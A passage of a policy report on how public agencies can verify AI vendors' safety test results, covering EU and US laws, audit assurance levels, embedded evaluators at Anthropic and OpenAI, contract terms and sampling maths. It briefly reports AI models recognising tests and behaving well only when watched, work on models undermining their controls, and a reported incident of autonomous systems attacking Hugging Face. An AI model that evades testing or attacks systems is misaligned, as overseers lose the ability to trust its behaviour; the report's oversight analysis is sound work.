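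Executive Order 14409 provides for government assessments of AI models' cyber capabilities, meaning roughly how useful the models would be for attacking computer systems. Developers take part voluntarily, the assessments are classified, and the framework behind them has not been published. White House officials said in August 2026 that the government would review only closed models for security risks for now, Will reported, citing The New York Times.

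Most buyers will therefore never see the results. They would probably learn little about a benefits chatbot from the results anyway, since a model that is useless to a hacker can still reveal someone's records. A developer that knowingly gave federal officials false test results could face criminal charges, even though the assessment is voluntary.

The standards agency NIST launched an AI evaluation platform in July 2026. Shared tools can save each agency from building its own. But a platform doesn't oblige a vendor to connect its product, so an agency still needs a contract that requires it. A platform also doesn't change the law on false reports or whistleblowers.

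### AI laws in Europe, California and New York

Several governments also have laws that regulate AI developers, including those that don't sell to the state. The table compares three of these laws with Britain's procurement rules.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Official testing | Penalty for a false statement | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies in stages | Yes, by regulators | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover; €15 million or 3% for developers of general-purpose models | EU-wide protection |
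| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Up to $1 million per violation | Protection for certain safety staff |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | General labor law |
| Britain's Procurement Act 2023 | In force since February 2025 | If the contract allows it | Possible exclusion from contracts; prosecution under fraud law | General employment law |

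Under the AI Act, software that helps decide who receives public benefits counts as high-risk. Its maker has to test it, document the results and declare that it meets the requirements. For most high-risk uses, the maker does this assessment itself. An outside body has to take part for some biometric systems if the maker has not fully applied official technical standards. An outside body also has to take part for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

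These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, an agency that buys a benefits system now would wait about a year before the law required even a self-assessment.

National regulators can demand a high-risk system's documentation and data and, in limited circumstances, its source code. A city that buys the system doesn't get these powers. Model contract terms for European public buyers include a right to audit, but the terms are voluntary. The fine for misleading information applies only to what a company tells regulators and outside assessors, so a false figure in a bid would fall under procurement, contract or fraud law.

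The Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models, which many other products build on. Since August 2026, it has been able to test these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to fine a developer that refuses access. Of the powers in these laws, this comes closest to a government check on a developer's safety report, though it covers the model and not the finished chatbot.

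California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and any use of outside evaluators. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, except those made reasonably and in good faith. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. According to Crowell & Moring, the state's attorney general announced a unit on November 17, 2026 to lead enforcement and provide technical expertise for investigations.

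Both acts concern disasters, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A developer's report could comply with either law without mentioning bias in benefit decisions or leaks of personal records. The small company that supplied the filter in the benefits example would have no duties under either act. Still, both states have their own false claims laws, which could apply if a vendor lied about a test to sell a product to a state agency.

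SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. These employees are the most likely to know about a falsified safety test, but the law would not have covered many of the people who exposed earlier frauds, such as the eClinicalWorks technician or the nurses who used NextGen's software. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader and includes contractors and former employees. Neither law provides rewards for whistleblowers.

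### Britain's general procurement rules

British public bodies buy AI under the same Procurement Act as everything else. For most contracts worth more than £5 million, the buyer has to set at least three performance indicators, measure the supplier against them every year and publish the results. A benefits agency buying a chatbot could make one indicator the chatbot's error rate on questions the supplier has not seen. It could instead choose uptime, response speed and customer satisfaction, which would not show whether the chatbot leaks records.

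The act gives buyers no general right to test an AI product, so a buyer that wants one has to put it in the contract. A bidder that provides misleading information risks exclusion from that purchase and possibly from later ones. For a company that depends on public contracts, this could cost far more than a fine. But an agency may be reluctant to exclude one of the few suppliers able to do the job. British employment law protects workers who disclose lawbreaking or a danger to health and safety, but it doesn't give them a share of any money recovered.

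### The staff, access and money to use a right to test

GSA's clause would directly benefit the federal officials whose disaster-planning contract left them unable to require testing. But with a right to test, agencies would still have to decide what to test, and the clause wouldn't provide the experts they told GAO they lacked.

Access can also fall short of what the contract promises. Under a "best efforts" clause, the vendor may provide a working connection to the live chatbot, or only send a series of emails explaining why one isn't ready. Zava advises buyers to try the connection during a pilot. Another reason to do so is that the agency can still choose a different vendor at that point. The agency's tests also have to look like ordinary use, or the vendor or the model could detect them.

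Writing the tests usually takes longer than running them. Suppose the benefits agency wants 2,000 realistic attempts to extract another person's records. An analyst who can write 40 a day would need 50 working days. Software could then run them overnight. If it marked 10% of the answers as unclear, a person could review those in ten hours, at three minutes each.

The agency might have only 15 days to test a minor update and 30 to test a major one, so it has to start writing its tests before the vendor gives notice. It needs to pay the analyst in advance and keep paying for new tests as the old ones become outdated. Agencies can share some of this cost, since many could use the same general questions on truthfulness, but attempts to trick the chatbot into revealing a disability claim have to fit the particular agency's records and rules.

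## Ways to verify AI developers' test results

A benefits agency that spends 50 days writing attacks on one chatbot can't do the same for every AI product it buys. For most products, it has to rely partly on someone else, such as a supplier who signs an attestation of the results or an auditor who inspects the supplier's records. The table rates six such arrangements against the five ways a test report can fail. Except in the attestation row, each rating is the chance that the arrangement exposes the failure. An attestation can only deter failures. The ratings are rough judgments because nobody has measured them for AI.

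| Arrangement | Skipped test | Invented result | Only the best run reported | Product tuned to the test | Different configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attestation with penalties | Deters | Deters | Deters if it covers every run | Little effect | Deters if it names the configuration |
| Held-out tests run by the buyer | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely | Likely, on the day of the test |
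| Audit paid for by the developer | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely after the audit ends |
| Audit assigned and paid for centrally | Likely | Likely | Likely | Possible | Unlikely after the audit ends |
| Evaluators resident in the laboratory | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely if a contractor made the change |
| Monitoring after purchase | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |

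A supplier's signed attestation increases the consequences of lying about test results, but someone else has to expose the lie because the attestation doesn't detect it. The attestation covers unreported test runs only if the supplier also attests that its list of runs is complete.

The buyer's own tests measure the product but reveal little about the accuracy of the vendor's report. If a chatbot leaks records in the agency's tests, the agency can reject it without working out whether the vendor skipped tests, invented results or reported only the favorable ones. But a good result covers only what the agency tested. If the vendor falsely certified that it had tested the chatbot in Spanish, and the agency tested only in English, the agency's tests would not reveal the false claim.

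An auditor can inspect records that a buyer never sees, including those of failed runs. But the auditor may not report them, which is why the two kinds of audit have different ratings in the table. In Gujarat, a reform that assigned auditors at random, paid them centrally and back-checked their work cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Resident evaluators work in the developer's offices and can watch the tests take place. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have prevented the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much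 earlier in development. Apollo has since become a resident evaluator, so it isn't neutral, but its point about timing is sound.

Residents would still never see the agency's chatbot, because they work at the company that makes the model and the prime contractor adds the instructions, filter and database elsewhere. Monitoring after purchase tracks the finished product through every change, but a claimant may lose her privacy before the agency learns that the vendor's report was wrong.

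### The four AI Assurance Levels

An "independent audit" of an AI developer can mean three weeks of account access or several years of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such audits apart. The level describes how much confidence the audit can give, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

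| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can't rule out | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
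| 2, moderate | Months; some of the models' internals, samples of test logs, incident records, staff interviews | Sloppy testing; cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; all models, detailed logs and relevant internal messages | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
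| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At Level 1, the auditor runs its own tests but accepts most of the developer's statements without checking them. It could find that a model does badly on new questions, but it would be unlikely to learn that the developer ran a published test ten times.

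Level 2 is the first level that would help a buyer much with selective reporting. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests to confirm that they took place as described. The auditor also checks for statistical signatures in the model's behavior to confirm that customers get the same model that was audited. But Level 2 still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, which would have been wrong at Bradken and Sapa.

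The top two levels need tools that did not exist in usable form when Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026. At Level 3, auditors must account for the developer's computing power so that the developer can't hide a large training run, and software must automatically detect changes in a model's behavior. Level 4 adds checks on the chips themselves and record-keeping software that has been mathematically proved correct. Engineers had tried out secure environments that protect both the auditor's tests and the developer's model, but only on small systems outside normal service. Brundage and colleagues called Level 3 at least very difficult and Level 4 infeasible, but thought that with heavy investment Level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and Level 4 late that year.

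They recommend Level 1 for all frontier developers (those whose models are no more than about a year behind the best) and Level 2 soon for the leading developers. They also want governments to include audit requirements in procurement, with the strictest requirements for areas such as health and defense.

This would give an agency better evidence about the model's developer, but not about the agency's own chatbot. Brundage and colleagues warn that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and that changing an instruction or filter can invalidate an audit's conclusion. The company that sells the filter may never have been audited.

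They want auditors' fees never to depend on the result, but they don't think that is enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. In other industries, letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble. They also call for progress toward other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and at Level 3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI developers. These staff know the work well, and their organizations would benefit from more demand for it.

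### METR's access at Anthropic

In the fall of 2026, two of the largest developers announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies. Both had joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic was the first AI developer to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, had started to receive this access. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to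 take out sensitive information.

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the support for the conclusions is missing, but they still have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence.

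METR also compared the public and private versions of an Anthropic report, which is closer to what a buyer of AI would need. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR was allowed to read put the central estimate just under two. It described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

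The public statement was true, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was about it. Only someone who read both versions could have noticed. A developer could likewise tell an agency that its model leaks "less than 5%" of the time when its internal estimate is 4.9%, plus or minus two percentage points.

METR had also criticized Anthropic before it began working inside the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) found in a review that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR released both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

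### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the program that followed is more modest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect it. METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire studies what happens inside models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract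 work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Transluce's task is the most relevant to vendor-reported tests, because it will examine OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and review selected tests and past transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

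| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Limits on publication | Published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic grants employee-like access and can withdraw it | Anthropic can redact non-public information but can't veto a report | The November report on research speed |
| METR at OpenAI | The two agree on a training run; METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, from before the program |
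| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed questions | As above, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable; OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | Two reports planned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for access | As above, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | One report planned |

All three evaluators may tell the public how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce's full findings also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The evaluators are in a better position than the firm that supervised eClinicalWorks, which eventually promised not to tell the government about its settlement with the company.

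Developers do not pay METR or Transluce for this work. METR is funded mostly by donations and refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses free computing credits from the companies. OpenAI covers the computing costs of Transluce's pilot and lends Transluce devices and desks. METR's payment terms already meet one of the conditions for Level 3. METR does not meet another, because a Level 3 auditor has the authority to examine anything, and METR has only the access that a developer allows.

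The main complaint about OpenAI's program is that assessors will have trouble finding out what employees know. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

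Auditors who can speak only to people on a company's list may miss false reports. At Sapa, a technician wrote to the plant manager that faking tests was a daily practice. An auditor restricted to the company's list might never have met that technician.

### A clearinghouse and federal research centers

Evaluators funded by donations can turn down developers' money, but donations may not cover audits of every company. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose paying for audits through a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The government would oversee the auditors but leave the testing to them. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to a government testing agency because they think recent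 Supreme Court rulings have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan pressure.

The plan resembles Gujarat's reform, and it would probably need back-checks too. Its main weakness is that joining is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can stay out. Agencies could fix this by buying only from members, because developers that stayed out would then lose their government business. Political pressure could still influence how a federal clearinghouse chooses auditors, so assigning them by lottery would be better than letting an official pick them.

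In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate existing federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models under Executive Order 14409. At present, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for the order's classified cyber tests and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The centers' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

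This would make the assessors independent of the seller but not of the buyer. A center that works for the Defense Department might hesitate to fail a model that the department badly wants to use. The proposal covers only a model's usefulness for cyberattacks, so the centers wouldn't report whether a benefits chatbot leaks records. They could presumably test for that if an agency asked and paid.

### Objections to outside audits

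Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets, particularly if the same auditor also works for a competitor. This worry is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on site, on devices that the company monitors, and by letting only some of the team see the most sensitive material. They can also tell an agency what it needs to know, such as whether the developer ran the test ten times, without revealing how the model works.

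Cost is a harder problem for small vendors. A Level 1 audit at $300,000 might exceed the whole price of a county's permit chatbot. But the county's vendor probably licenses its model from a large developer, and one audit of that model can serve everyone who buys it. A $600,000 audit split among 100 agencies costs each of them $6,000. The vendor then has to test only what it added. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, from the AI research group TAIRC, suggests that small agencies share testing tools, run careful pilots, or narrow what the system may do. Narrowing is probably the cheapest of these, and keeping a chatbot disconnected from the claims database prevents it from leaking claims stored there.

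More funding may ease the shortage of auditors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Some of this new capacity brings new conflicts of interest. Accenture also helps governments deploy AI, so the company that evaluated the model in an agency's chatbot could also be the parent of the agency's prime contractor. The agency should ask about such ties before relying on the evaluation.

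Some critics think existing evaluators are too close to the developers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared resident evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, which might require an accountant to give up an audit, and that it worked from a research center that also housed some of those people.

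METR's critical review in May is evidence against the strongest version of this objection, since a captured evaluator would not have published it. But one review doesn't show what METR would do if Anthropic threatened to end its access. A clearinghouse could remove the financial pressure on auditors, but it could do much less about friendships, because most of the people able to test these models come from a small field and know one another.

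Audits also take time. Liu argues that the delay would be manageable for the federal research centers because they already have the contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. It would still be a problem for an ordinary product. If an audit takes two months and the developer releases a new version every month, the report is out of date when it arrives. Brundage and colleagues would match each type of check to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine how a company makes its decisions once or twice a year, review major releases as they happen, and leave the model's daily behavior to automated tests. An audit would then apply only under stated conditions, such as a particular model version and filter setting, and would lapse when they changed.

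### A contract for the benefits chatbot

An agency can write the useful parts of these arrangements into its own contract. In the benefits example, the prime contractor combines a developer's model, another company's filter and the agency's claims database. The contract could include seven terms:

- The test report names the exact chatbot it covers, with the model version, instructions, filter version, data connections and date. Figures for the model alone go on a separate line.
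- The contractor lists every test run on that chatbot, including runs that failed or stopped early. The testing software numbers the runs, so a deleted one leaves a gap.
- The contractor keeps the raw logs until three years after the contract ends. They show each attack, the chatbot's full reply, the time and the grade. The tests use fictional claimants, so the logs hold no real person's records.
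- The agency can repeat or regrade any result. It picks the sample by lottery after the report arrives, and also runs held-out tests from an ordinary claimant's account without notice.
- After a new model version, a revised instruction, a changed filter or data source, or a new subcontractor, the contractor repeats the tests. If the new version fails, the contractor restores the old one.
- A named person who oversaw the testing signs the report, and payment depends on its being true.
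- Employees of the contractor, the model's developer and the filter company can report problems directly to the agency's inspector general, and all three companies promise not to punish them.

The list of changes that trigger retesting comes largely from TAIRC, which also recommends the dated record of the configuration. In the earlier example, the contractor's bid quoted a 98% figure for the developer's model. Under the first term, the contractor could still quote that figure, but the line for the chatbot would stay blank until someone tested the chatbot.

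The contractor can promise only what its suppliers allow. A large developer probably won't hand over all its logs to a contractor with one chatbot. The agency could instead accept a signed statement of how many times the developer ran the test, along with the findings of a Level 2 auditor who had repeated a sample. If the developer refuses both without explanation, the agency can treat that as a bad sign, as Brundage and colleagues suggest auditors do when they are refused access.

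The signature matters mostly if the case reaches court, because it shows who knew what. Brundage and colleagues also cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. A signature is not enough by itself, though. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at Bradken, certified the company's steel for decades while falsifying test results.

GSA's clause already gives federal buyers some of these rights, including tests on the live system and notice of harmful changes. The main additions would be the complete list of runs, the raw logs and the reporting channel for developers' employees. These add little work for a contractor that tests properly, since testing software can produce the logs automatically.

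### How many results to recheck

Suppose the contractor's log shows 2,000 attempts to extract records, with 98% marked as resisted. But 5% of the entries are leaks that someone falsely marked as resisted. The true figure is 93%, below the agency's minimum of 95%.

If 5% of the entries are false, the chance that a random sample of 20 contains no false entries is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. An analyst who rereads 20 entries therefore has a 64% chance of finding at least one false entry. To raise that chance to 95%, the analyst has to reread 59 entries, which takes about three hours at three minutes each.

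| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 20 rechecks find at least one | Rechecks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

An analyst needs about 59 rechecks whether the log has 2,000 entries or 2 million, which is why sampling suits AI tests well. The number is much lower only when the log is very short. For a log of 100 entries, five of which are false, 45 rechecks are enough.

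If an agency rechecks 20 entries and finds none false, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of all the entries are false. This assumes that the analyst recognizes every false entry they recheck. If 5% of the entries are false and the analyst misses 40% of the false ones they recheck, perhaps because a leak is subtle, the agency needs 99 rechecks instead of 59 for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

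The false entries may also be concentrated in one part of the log. If all 100 are among the 200 Spanish attempts, half of the Spanish entries are false, and an analyst who rereads five of them at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one false entry. The analyst should therefore draw some entries at random from each language and type of attack, as well as from the log as a whole.

An agency with many contracts can deter the same fraud with half as many rechecks if it checks more contracts lightly instead of a few thoroughly. In the earlier inspection game, a 10% chance of detection was enough to deter a vendor. If the agency does 59 rechecks on each contract it checks, it has to check about 10.5% of its contracts, which averages 6.2 rechecks per contract across all of them. If it does 20, it has to check about 16%, but the average falls to 3.1. The advantage shrinks if getting access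 to each contractor's logs takes a lot of work.

### What would still get through

A reviewer who rereads the log can catch a false grade, but not a made-up conversation. A contractor could have an AI model write 2,000 convincing transcripts in an afternoon. The numbered runs make this riskier for the contractor, and repeating some of the attacks on the saved version might reveal the fabrication if the real chatbot behaves much worse than the invented one. But a contractor that controls the testing software could renumber the runs. Ruling that out would require the tamper-evident records of Level 4.

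The contract also covers only the tests done under it. The developer may have tried 30 versions of the model before the contractor licensed one, and may have published the score that benefited most from chance. The agency's own tests will show whether the finished chatbot is good enough, but they won't correct the published figure, which the next agency may rely on.

A model that recognizes tests could still behave well in all of them, even realistic tests run from an ordinary account. Resident evaluators who can read the model's unedited reasoning have a better chance of noticing that it recognizes tests, as long as this shows up in the reasoning.

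The seven terms also won't produce a test that nobody thought of, such as the test for flattery that OpenAI lacked. The benefits chatbot could have a perfect record on leaks and still politely talk people out of appealing a refusal. The agency is most likely to learn of this through claimants' complaints and the reporting channel.

A test of this size can miss rare failures. Even if the chatbot resists all 2,000 attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.15%, or about one in 670. At that rate, a thief using software to make 10,000 attempts could expect to get about 15 people's records. The agency can make this less likely by limiting how many questions each account can ask per day, which protects claimants whether or not the test report was honest.
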